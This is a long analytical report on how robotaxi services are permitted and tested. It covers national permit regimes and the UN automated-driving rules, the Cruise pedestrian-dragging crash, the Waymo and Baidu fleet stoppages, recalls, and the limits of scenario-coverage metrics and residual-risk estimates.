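| Japan | Approval of the vehicle by the transport ministry, and permission for the service from the prefecture's public safety commission | Technical checks on the vehicle, and an operating plan that covers monitoring and the response to accidents |
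| China | Local permits in stages, from track tests to road tests to carrying passengers | Track test results and the record from earlier stages |

The British Act is coming into force in steps. The government planned to finish in the second half of 2027 and to permit pilot services earlier. In January 2026, China told the UN forum about a corresponding national regulation based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

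These regulators gather quite different evidence. In California and Texas, no state examiner tests the taxi on a standard set of emergency scenarios before the service opens to the public. China's permit process includes track tests before the car goes on the road, so officials can directly observe some basic responses. Japan's regulators pay particular attention to how the operator is organised, because the permit also covers who watches the vehicles and who goes to the scene of an accident. An operator with nobody nearby to send could fail that part of the examination even if its taxis were excellent at avoiding collisions.

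Staged permits let an authority learn from each stage before it allows the next. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, favours starting in controlled, well-mapped places and expanding as safety data accumulates. This works well for common problems, such as unnecessary braking. But suppose that once in every 5 million miles a collision leaves someone lying next to a taxi. A fleet that drives 500,000 miles in one stage has only about a 10 per cent chance of having such a collision. The authority would learn almost nothing from a clean record about how the taxi responds, so it needs a test that recreates the situation or convincing test results from the developer.

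Filing an emergency-response plan with the state doesn't show that the plan works either. That takes an exercise with a fire crew.

All five systems allow officials to suspend or withdraw permission in some circumstances. California used this power against Cruise on 24 October 2023, 22 days after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. The motor vehicle department's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Misrepresentation is a risk in any system that relies on the developer's evidence, because a regulator can't judge a crash properly if the company decides which part of the recording to show. Regulators should make the right to obtain the complete data directly a condition of the first permit.

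### Should the official tests have fixed pass marks?

The UN rules leave most pass marks to the developer's safety case. Japan's representative, presenting the drafts in March 2026, said they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

There are good reasons not to rely on a fixed list of tests. An airport shuttle at 20 km/h and a city taxi at 60 km/h face different dangers, so a single list would be too hard for one or too easy for the other. Developers can also tune their cars to the speeds and distances in a known test. Fixed tests become outdated quickly if they assume particular sensors or software. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, welcomed the UN rules' neutrality about technology and type of use, according to the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated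 vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Some open-source autopilots also pass a hard case and then fail an easier one, which is another argument against relying on a short list.

The standard that replaces the list is the main difficulty. It requires an ADS to be free from unreasonable safety risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports calls this comparison insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. Suppose one developer's model of a careful driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and another's in 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car with the slower reaction travels about 10 metres farther before responding. Both developers could say their taxi matches a careful human, even if one would hit a pedestrian the other would avoid. Under the July proposals for the UN guidance, manufacturers would be asked to explain how they determine and apply the concept of a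 competent and careful driver, with allowance for national differences, which would make their choice visible but wouldn't set a limit.

Consumer Reports fears that a safety case could become a developer's own unreviewed statement that its vehicle is safe, so it asks for an independent assessment by NHTSA or outside experts. AAMVA also wants third-party review, along with public summaries that protect confidential business information. A city could learn from a summary how many kinds of sensor failure the developer tested and where the taxi stopped, without seeing any source code.

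Industry agrees with part of this criticism. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that the comparison with a careful driver lacks objective measurement criteria, and it wants regulators to develop scenario-based metrics. It points out that US law requires federal safety standards to be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can certify their own cars. The Alliance still supported adopting the GTR as a first step.

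The Alliance disagrees with the consumer group about supervision. It argues that rules about a company's internal processes don't create a minimum level of safety, and that outside review doesn't remove the subjectivity. It also warns that third-party or witness testing may lack the technical capacity to assess an ADS across the full range of complex scenarios. The point about processes is strong, because a well-run company can still build a taxi that fails to detect a person on the ground. The objection to outside review is weaker. A reviewer needs little subjective judgement to notice that a safety case contains no test of a lidar failure during a turn. And an outside tester doesn't have to cover every scenario to catch false or careless reports, as the example with 30 repeated tests shows.

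The trade association is less consistent about absolute requirements. The January draft stated that the ADS's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance considers this unachievable because of hidden objects, unpredictable people and the physics of stopping, and would prefer a standard of unreasonable risk. But that standard has no numerical threshold either, and Consumer Reports notes that in the United States, findings of unreasonable risk arise mainly from defect and noncompliance cases. Before a launch, it would help an engineer no more than the comparison with a careful driver.

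In a Consumer Reports survey from December 2024, 59 per cent of US adults strongly supported, and another 20 per cent somewhat supported, a "vision test" to show that an automated car detects and responds to people and objects as well as a human driver. A test that only counted detected objects would be misleading, because high detection scores did not reliably predict safe driving in the experiments with a Volkswagen Passat. The test also has to let the car drive towards the object and measure how it responds.

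The UN texts also have gaps in how they connect requirements to tests. In September 2026 the United Kingdom identified requirements in Regulation 185 with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date for guidance that could help, about two months after the regulation is due to take effect. A second phase of work, which will run until January 2029, includes driving systems that use a single AI model for the whole task. Japan is concerned about these systems because their decisions are hard to reproduce and their crashes are hard to trace to a cause. Both problems would make repeated tests and root-cause analyses less convincing. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving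 Systems Adopted* (2026) treats the rules as a beginning and warns against regarding them as definitive validation of the technology.

A reasonable compromise would be to set pass marks for a few emergencies that every robotaxi can face, and leave the rest to the safety case. Behaviour after a collision is the best candidate. The January draft required the vehicle to remain stationary "unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer. The Alliance objected that help may not be nearby. A waiting taxi could block a rural road for a long time, but the regulator could write exceptions into the rule and let a trained operator release the taxi. An examiner could then stage a light impact with a dummy at a randomly chosen spot, and fail any taxi that moves before it has permission. The developer would know the rule in advance, but could prepare for the test only by making the taxi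 stay still.

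## What incidents in running services show that earlier tests missed

A robotaxi fleet that carries the public soon drives farther than its test cars did, and it encounters events that nobody staged in testing. When one of these goes badly, investigators can work out what the taxi should have done, what it did, and whether any earlier test covered the case. Enough public evidence exists to do this for the Cruise crash of October 2023 and the stoppage of Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025. For a similar stoppage in Wuhan, China, in March 2026, the public knows roughly what happened but not why.

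### The Cruise crash, second by second

In January 2024, Cruise (2024) gave California's utilities commission the reports of two investigations it had paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car's behaviour. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

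The robotaxi, which had no passengers, pulled away from a green light alongside a Nissan in the lane to its left. On the far side of the junction, a woman stepped into the crosswalk against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
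| −7.9 s | The woman enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is doing 9 km/h and keeps accelerating, because its software predicts that she will be out of the way. |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It is now doing 22 km/h. |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking. |
| −0.8 s | She lands about 6.5 metres in front of the robotaxi, which is doing 30 km/h. |
| −0.25 s | The ADS commands braking and steering. |
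| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its left front wheel then runs over her. |
| +1.78 s | The robotaxi stops. |
| +1.83 s | It starts to move again, with the woman underneath. |
| +3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car. |
| +5.8 s | The ADS registers a problem with the wheels and begins to stop. |
| +8.8 s | The robotaxi comes to rest about 6 metres farther on, with a wheel on her leg. |

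The first stop lasted a twentieth of a second. Exponent's standard for what should have happened next was an alert human driver, who would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Why the robotaxi pulled over

Cruise had designed the ADS to choose its response to a collision according to who was involved, where the contact was and how severe it seemed. The car stayed where it was after some collisions and pulled over out of traffic after many others. According to Exponent's analysis in Cruise's filing, the ADS misclassified this crash as a side impact, so it chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

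The ADS located the contact from its record of where nearby objects had been just before the impact. The woman was so close to the front of the car that the lidar detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the ADS placed her at the side of the car. The correct response depended on her position. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have corrected the error, because the software gave the same collision response for every object that was not a vehicle.

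The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the pull-over should not have moved it. But the map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the ADS did not accept the spot as a stopping place and drove on. If either the ADS's estimate of the impact location or the map had been right, the robotaxi would probably have stayed where it was. A test of post-crash behaviour on a correctly mapped street could therefore have missed the problem, even with a dummy in the right position.

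Pulling over reduces risk when the main danger is other traffic, but not when a person is under the car and could be hurt by its movement. The ADS never detected that the woman was under the car. It stopped only because one wheel had turned farther than the others, which the software classified as a vehicle fault. This fault response limited the harm by luck, and without it the robotaxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

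The remote operators, contractors in Arizona, received a three-second video within seconds and connected to the car while it was pulling over. One of them later described seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing bumps. They had enough information to keep the car still, but the ADS could move it without their permission. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* lists waiting for such permission among the precautions that would have prevented the dragging.

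### Could the robotaxi have avoided her?

The published accounts appear to disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided the woman. Exponent concludes that it might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman, citing a later page of the same analysis, writes that braking at the moment she entered the lane would have prevented any contact.

The margin was small. From 30 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs a little over 4 metres to stop, and one braking at 6 m/s² needs between 5 and 6. With 6.5 metres available, the ADS had between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds to react, depending on the assumed braking rate, but it took about half a second. Exponent also thought human drivers would probably have hit her, so the first impact is weaker evidence of a defect than the movement that followed.

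The ADS had an earlier chance to slow down, though. Almost five seconds before the impact, its predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The ADS checked whether either of them would cross its own path, but not whether they would hit each other. It held its speed for about a second after the Nissan struck her, and sped up slightly.

A track or simulator test for this needs the taxi and two other road users. One road user hits the other, and the tester watches whether the taxi slows down before anything enters its lane. Scenarios with only one other road user, such as a cut-in or a crossing pedestrian, don't test that ability. According to Koopman, Cruise staff used the terms "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when they discussed tracking a pedestrian through such an impact. The French list of secondary accidents suggests that other experts think this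 kind of event is worth considering.

### What Cruise found when it looked

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of its driverless software, produced over two years. It describes a defect that could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running extensive simulations to find out how often this might recur. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

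Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by the time of the crash. At the estimated rates, they had only about a 5 to 40 per cent chance of encountering such a collision in that distance, so more supervised driving would have been a poor way to find the defect. Engineers could examine comparable cases in simulation within weeks once they knew what to look for. Cruise could already run simulations before the crash, but apparently it either lacked this scenario or had run it in a form that did not trigger the error.

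Even at a rate this low, a large service can also have repeated collisions. A fleet of 3,000 taxis that each drive 150 miles a day would have a collision about every three weeks at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and about every seven months at one per 100 million miles.

Cruise corrected the collision software and said the updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. That confirms the fix for one set of positions and speeds, but not for someone lying farther back or at a different angle. The recall did not address the late braking.

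Cruise has closed, so nobody will learn how the fix performed in a driverless service. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which ended the agency's investigation, covers 2,759 reports that Cruise identified. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision with one. The car had tried to avoid the person in all five collisions, three of which caused injuries.

### What the regulators heard

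An incident can improve later tests only if the people who judge those tests learn everything that happened. According to Quinn Emanuel's investigation, included in Cruise's filing, more than 100 Cruise employees knew by the morning after the crash that the car had moved forward with the woman underneath. The company planned to show officials a 45-second video at meetings and answer their questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

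Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership but no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, though it did not interview any of the regulators. Stanford CIS (2024) criticises the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis and notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The redactions include parts of the description of how the ADS detected a collision, so outside engineers can't fully reconstruct the system's decision.

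### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But when a car's software was uncertain, it could send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the car then waited for the reply.

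Waymo (2026) later gave the utilities commission a timeline. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and the answers slowed. Meanwhile, some cars stood at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park its cars or call them back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and counted as needing outside help. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is almost certainly the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars there.

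Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one for every four successful crossings. A developer who tested one car at one dark junction would therefore probably have seen it pass, and could have repeated the test many times without finding anything wrong. The missing scenario was a whole fleet at dark junctions for hours while sharing the same remote agents.

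Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That seems right about the crossings, but management and software are harder to separate in the case of the waiting. Waymo's engineers had decided that a car should wait at a junction until somebody answered, and its managers had to provide enough people to answer, so whether either decision was reasonable depended on the other.

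Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A precaution that made a small fleet safer became an obstruction when the fleet grew. This could happen without any change in the software, so a developer who repeats tests only after software updates would miss it, and growth of the fleet should also trigger new tests.

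In response, Waymo set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should let staff act sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This will shorten the queue, but the cars will cross more junctions without an agent's confirmation. Waymo's account gives no figure for how often agents had told a car to wait, so a regulator can't tell from it how much the confirmations had improved safety.

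Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman, who wants regulators to demand proof that the cars will respond properly to an earthquake. Stanford CIS points out that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require freeing the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the ADS and the remote agents treat each car separately.

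### The outage in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go began to stop on roads across Wuhan. The first stopped at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026), and a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, 2026). Police recorded no injuries, although some of the stationary cars were involved in minor collisions.

Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. Customer service did not answer his calls, and after about half an hour a recorded message gave the cause as a "network issue". The doors worked, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after the emergency call system in the cabin responded, and the trip, which should have taken 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

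Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. That is also the "expected" minimal risk condition, provided the cars could still detect their surroundings and steer. If a car reached the roadside hours later, it could have done so earlier, unless the original fault had disabled it until then.

The cause remains unconfirmed. Police suspected a system failure. Zhu thought the link between the cars and Baidu's central system had probably failed, and a commentary by 凤凰网 presents this as fact without naming a source. Wuhan's transport authority promised in April to publish its findings. As of early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the corrections, according to FintecDaily (2026).

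The right test depends on the cause. If the cars lost their connection, engineers could reproduce the event by disconnecting them and watching where each one stops. If the central system stayed connected but sent a faulty command or update, that test would miss the problem, and engineers would have to send bad data from a simulated control centre to see whether the cars reject it.

The two stoppages look alike from the pavement, but they differ in what is known about each part of the service:

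| | San Francisco, December 2025 | Wuhan, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Response of the cars | They crossed most dark signals, but some waited at junctions. | They stopped on roads, some of them in fast traffic. |
| Dependence on the network | Some crossings needed an answer from a remote agent. | An expert suspects a lost link to the central system. |
| Capacity of remote staff | Requests outran the agents from about 5 p.m. | One passenger got no answer for half an hour, while another reached staff within seconds. |
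| Correction | Alerts for sudden rises in requests, and a way to mark blacked-out regions | Not published by early September |

Even in San Francisco, the mobile network may have played a larger part than the table suggests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo blames the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections. A car stands still whether it has lost its connection or is waiting for an answer to its request, so a test has to reproduce each condition separately to show which one the service handles badly.

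At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars. Two days later, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) published company figures of about 70 agents on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all 829 cars in the blackout had asked for help at once, and 70 agents had handled only those requests, at two minutes each, the last car would have waited about 24 minutes.

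China suspended approvals for robotaxis for several months after the outage. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*, reported in July that approvals had resumed. In August, users in Wuhan could again order cars in some outer districts. The final draft of a mandatory Chinese standard requires the ADS to control the car safely by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This requirement addresses the suspected cause of the outage, which has not been confirmed.

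### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

A stopped robotaxi can do serious harm without hitting anyone. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes during the San Francisco blackout and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

City dispatchers also had trouble reaching the company. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, but that training doesn't help a crew that needs to speak to someone at the company. The same surge of requests that left the cars waiting also slowed the hotline, so the hotline failed at the same time as the system it was meant to back up.

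In January, a Waymo representative told the utilities commission about a "small number of instances" of obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo's written answer mentions two cars that emergency crews had to move. Neither statement contradicts the city's list, but a count of moved cars reveals little about a 40-minute delay. Developers should record how long each emergency vehicle had to wait and ask the crews what happened, since the company's own data may not show why a fire engine turned round.

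Robotaxis can also obstruct emergency crews when there is no citywide emergency. At a shooting in Austin in early 2026, an ambulance looked for another route around a Waymo. Axios reports that the company said the episode lasted less than three minutes and police said it had no serious consequences. Even if a remote operator works quickly to understand a confusing scene, three minutes is a long delay for someone with a gunshot wound, so an exercise with emergency crews needs a time limit based on the patient's needs.

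Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency management department, told a hearing that her responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, Futurism reports. Waymo agreed at the hearing that city crews should not have to do this. WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* describes continuing complaints. Waymo cites policy changes and further training since the blackout. Texas has tightened its permit rules after similar incidents, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

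Expansion makes testing harder because every new city has its own fire engines, road closures and police gestures. The Star reported in August that Waymo's cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared for. A set of test scenarios that was nearly complete for Phoenix can have large gaps in the next city, even though the software has improved since.

### Recalls since 2023

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect has to file a recall with NHTSA, even if it can correct the defect with a software update. The filings are short, but they name the defect, which many incident reports do not. These concern crashes or the way a robotaxi stops, moves off or responds to a hazard:

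| Recall | Vehicles or software units | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, April 2023 | 300 | The ADS could mispredict how buses and other articulated vehicles move. |
| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | The car could pull over after hitting a person low on the ground. |
| Zoox, March 2025 | 258 | The car could brake unexpectedly hard. |
| Zoox, 2025 | Not given here | The car could move off with a person lying beside it. |
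| Cruise, August 2024 | 1,194 | The car could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Nearly 4,000 | The car could drive past ramp closures into construction sites. |

*Ads software error may cause crash* (2023) summarises the first of these, a gap in a model of other road users. When an articulated bus turns, its rear section follows a different path from the front. A simulator that represents every vehicle as one rigid box can't reproduce that movement, so the taxi could pass thousands of simulated encounters with buses and still misjudge a real bus.

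The braking defect in *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) is more surprising, because the taxi created the danger by braking when somebody came up behind it. Collisions from behind already dominated the Californian crash records, but a tester who assumes that the driver behind is to blame has little reason to check what the taxi did to provoke the crash. A test for this defect needs a cyclist or car that approaches from behind while the road ahead is empty, and it should fail any taxi that brakes without a reason.

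Zoox's two recalls and Cruise's recall of November 2023 also involve a stop or a restart that made things worse. No description in the table lists a broken sensor, computer or brake as the cause, so fault injection, however thorough, would probably not have found these defects. It is still just as necessary, because a company can repair a broken part at the depot without a recall, and good fault handling leaves few traces in public files.

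Recall totals are a poor way to compare companies, because a company that looks hard for defects and reports them promptly will have more recalls than one that does neither. The number of vehicles recalled is also a poor measure, since a single software error affects every car that runs the same version.

### Incidents in proportion

These cases are all failures, so they can't show how often the cars did well. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said in November 2026 that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Waymo, which had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, also says it has a record of improving road safety. Both claims come from the companies. To check them, an outsider would need the number of crashes at each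 level of severity, the distance driven, and a comparison with human drivers on the same kinds of road.

How soon a fleet's record can show whether it is safer than human drivers depends heavily on the severity of the crashes counted. Baidu reported more than 240 million driverless kilometres by the middle of 2026. If human drivers on those roads had one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, they would have had about 2.4 over that distance, and a fleet ten times safer would have had about 0.24. Even a fleet no safer than the human drivers would have had about a 9 per cent chance of having no fatal crashes. Minor crashes are far more common, so they give a reliable ratio much sooner, but that ratio may not hold for fatal crashes.

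None of these rates would include the Wuhan passenger who sat for two hours on a ring road, or the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. A service can have fewer crashes than human drivers and still block a city's streets. Stoppages need their own rate, such as the minutes robotaxis obstruct traffic per million miles.

A rising number of complaints is hard to interpret without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. If reports of blocked fire engines double while the distance driven triples, the rate per mile falls by a third. The fire department still has twice as many delays, so the company and the city can disagree in good faith about whether things are improving.

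Incident reports also leave out the harm that tests prevented. If an engineer finds in simulation that the taxi misjudges a tram and corrects the software, the defect causes no collision for anyone to report. A regulator can estimate this benefit by asking the developer which defects its tests found before launch, how dangerous those defects were, and whether the corrected software still passes the tests.

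Outsiders find it hardest to establish whether the developer had already tested the case. Cruise might never have simulated a person under the car, or it might have done so with a dummy that the lidar could see. Waymo might have rehearsed a power cut with too few cars. A developer needs to add a scenario if it never tested the case, or improve the existing one if the test was inadequate. The Cruise investigations run to almost 200 pages, but both Quinn Emanuel and Exponent excluded the company's wider safety processes. An investigator of the next serious incident should ask for the test records from before the incident, including the tests that the taxi passed.

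## How far scenario coverage can support a claim of safety

An incident on the road can show that a test was missing. Before launch, a developer has to argue the opposite, that no important test is missing, and usually relies on scenario coverage to do it. The argument has five steps:

1. The developer knows which scenarios matter in the taxi's ODD.
2. The tests represent those scenarios.
3. The taxi passes the tests.
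4. A taxi that passes a test also responds safely to the same situation on the road.
5. The risk of the service is therefore acceptable.

A coverage figure mainly supports the second step. A taxi could pass every test even if the list leaves out people lying on the ground, or if the simulator's cameras work better than real ones.

UN Regulation 185 makes coverage an official part of the evidence. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the main clauses in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The developer has to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", and assessors check whether simulation, track and road tests together cover enough. None of the quoted clauses sets a minimum percentage. In *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026), Inside Global Tech expects regulators to audit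 the scenario analysis for coverage of reasonably foreseeable conditions. Since the developer proposes both the measure and the target, the auditor has to know what each measure can miss.

### What a coverage figure counts

Testers use "coverage" to mean different things. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) mentions the share of the software's code that the tests run, the situations they include, the types of scenario, and the parameter values. A taxi can run every line of its braking code on an empty street, so code coverage is weak evidence of how it behaves in traffic.

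*SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD. Nobody can list all of them, so in practice a coverage percentage is measured against an incomplete list. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) identifies this problem in methods that sort recorded events into typical groups. The groups cover the scenario space only if the features that describe each event are complete. If engineers describe pedestrians by position, speed and clothing but not posture, the tests can cover every combination of those features and still not include a person lying down.

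Under the UN rules, developers can also measure coverage by what the taxi did in the tests. A hundred different encounters with pedestrians may cover the inputs well, but if the taxi braked gently in all of them, none shows how it performs an emergency stop.

### Ten parameters with five values each

Suppose a scenario has ten parameters, such as speed, gap, light and road grip, and each has five possible values. That makes 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, concrete cases. A computer that needs one second per case would finish in 113 days, while a fault-injection rig that needs 12 minutes per case would take 223 years. An eleventh parameter with five values would multiply both times by five.

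Testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every value of each parameter occurs at least once with every value of every other parameter. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. One test covers 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary. A few dozen are enough if a program chooses them well.

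*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs was enough to find more than 90 per cent of software failures. It recommends adding random tests because some faults appear only when more inputs are combined. *ComOpT* (2021) applies combination testing to driving. Its program picks each new scenario to cover as many new combinations as possible and excludes impossible ones, such as a left turn on a straight road. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), ComOpT found numerous failures in Baidu's Apollo.

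Covering combinations is a way to find weak points with few tests, but even complete pairwise coverage can miss a dangerous case. For example, a taxi might fail only when a person is lying down, the street is dark and the taxi is setting off after an impact. If each of these three parameters has five values, there are 125 combinations. Forty tests can include at most 40 of them, so at least two-thirds go untested.

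If each parameter has five values, covering every combination of three parameters takes at least 125 tests, and every combination of four takes at least 625. A simulator can easily run that many, but choosing the parameters is harder. The Cruise crash depended on the woman's position, her raised leg and a misplaced lane edge in the map. No program can test the leg and the map error together unless someone has entered both as parameters.

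*WM-Cov* (2026) scores coverage as a weighted average of the share of individual categories tested and the share of pairs of categories tested. If the tests include every category but only 60 per cent of the pairs, equal weights give a score of 80 per cent. An assessor who sees only that score can't tell whether the missing pairs are harmless or include every sensor failure at a junction, so the developer should also provide a list of the gaps.

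Parameter-space coverage measures how much of a parameter's range the tests have covered. Testers usually divide the range into cells and count the cells that contain a test. The result depends on where the range starts. If a developer tests speeds of 5, 10 and 15 km/h and so on, it can fill every cell without testing below 1.8 km/h, where the Zoox software could lose track of a person beside the car. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* proposes tests at both ends of every cell and at any value where safety is known to change, with extra samples where the risk is high. This catches thresholds that engineers know about, but Zoox's engineers would first have had to suspect that this one existed.

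A third measure weights each scenario by its exposure, meaning how often it occurs in driving. This stops a developer from raising its score by adding hundreds of unusual cases, but it gives almost no weight to rare dangers. Suppose the tests cover the situations in 99.99 per cent of driving hours. If the chance of a death in each remaining hour is 1 in 1,000, deaths in those hours alone would average one for every 10 million hours of driving.

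*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) addresses this problem by identifying the subsets of data where a mistake would matter most, such as partly hidden pedestrians at long distance. Testers then spend more of their checking time on those subsets. The approach seems sound for dangers that people can identify.

### Adding up the risk

A footnote to the European Commission's 2022 regulation also gives one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) as an indicative limit, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The limit applies to all situations combined. Developers may use other measures if they can show that these also lead to an absence of unreasonable risk.

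To compare a taxi with such a limit, a developer can add up the risk from every scenario, as Op den Camp and de Gelder do, but has to include what nobody has tested:

total risk = sum over tested scenarios of (frequency × probability of harm) + untested remainder

The invented figures below count only deaths. On this scale, the EU's limit is 100 deaths per billion hours.

| Scenario | How often it occurs | Chance of a death each time | Deaths per billion hours |
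|---|---|---|---|
| Close cut-in | Once every 10 hours | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | Once every 100 hours | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| Sensor failure during a turn | Once every 10,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Total for tested scenarios | | | 30 |

The tested scenarios account for less than a third of the limit. But a single untested situation that occurs once in a million hours and kills someone one time in ten would add 100 deaths per billion hours, more than three times the total in the table. Untested situations can therefore determine whether the overall total stays within the limit, and they are the only part of the calculation for which the developer has no test results.

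Myers and Saigol suggest a maximum rate of harm for each functional scenario, but the total harm this allows grows with the number of scenarios. If each limit is one death per billion hours, 50 scenarios would allow up to 50 deaths in that time, and 500 would allow up to 500. A developer could make the same taxi pass more easily by splitting "cut-in" into ten narrower scenarios, so the regulator also needs a limit on the total rate of harm.

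Even a reliable total doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. EU law compares the taxi with a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists other principles that ISO 21448 accepts, such as matching a comparable existing system or reducing the risk as far as reasonably possible. These principles can lead to different conclusions. A taxi that causes 80 deaths per billion hours is below the EU's indicative limit, but if a cheap extra sensor would halve that number, the developer has not reduced the risk as far as it reasonably could.

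### Estimating what nobody has tested

A developer can estimate how often unknown scenarios will turn up, even though it can't test them. The simplest way is to track how quickly new types of event still appear. If the first 1,000 hours of a road trial produce 200 new types and the tenth 1,000 hours produce two, the developer's list of known types is becoming more complete.

Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next event will be of a type not yet seen. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a test fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events, and 50 types have occurred only once, the estimated chance is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5 per cent. The fleet could easily have missed those 50 types, which suggests that there are others it did miss.

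The estimate has a wide margin of error. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a standard upper bound that it uses as a baseline for a new method:

upper bound = (types seen once ÷ t) + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) ÷ t)

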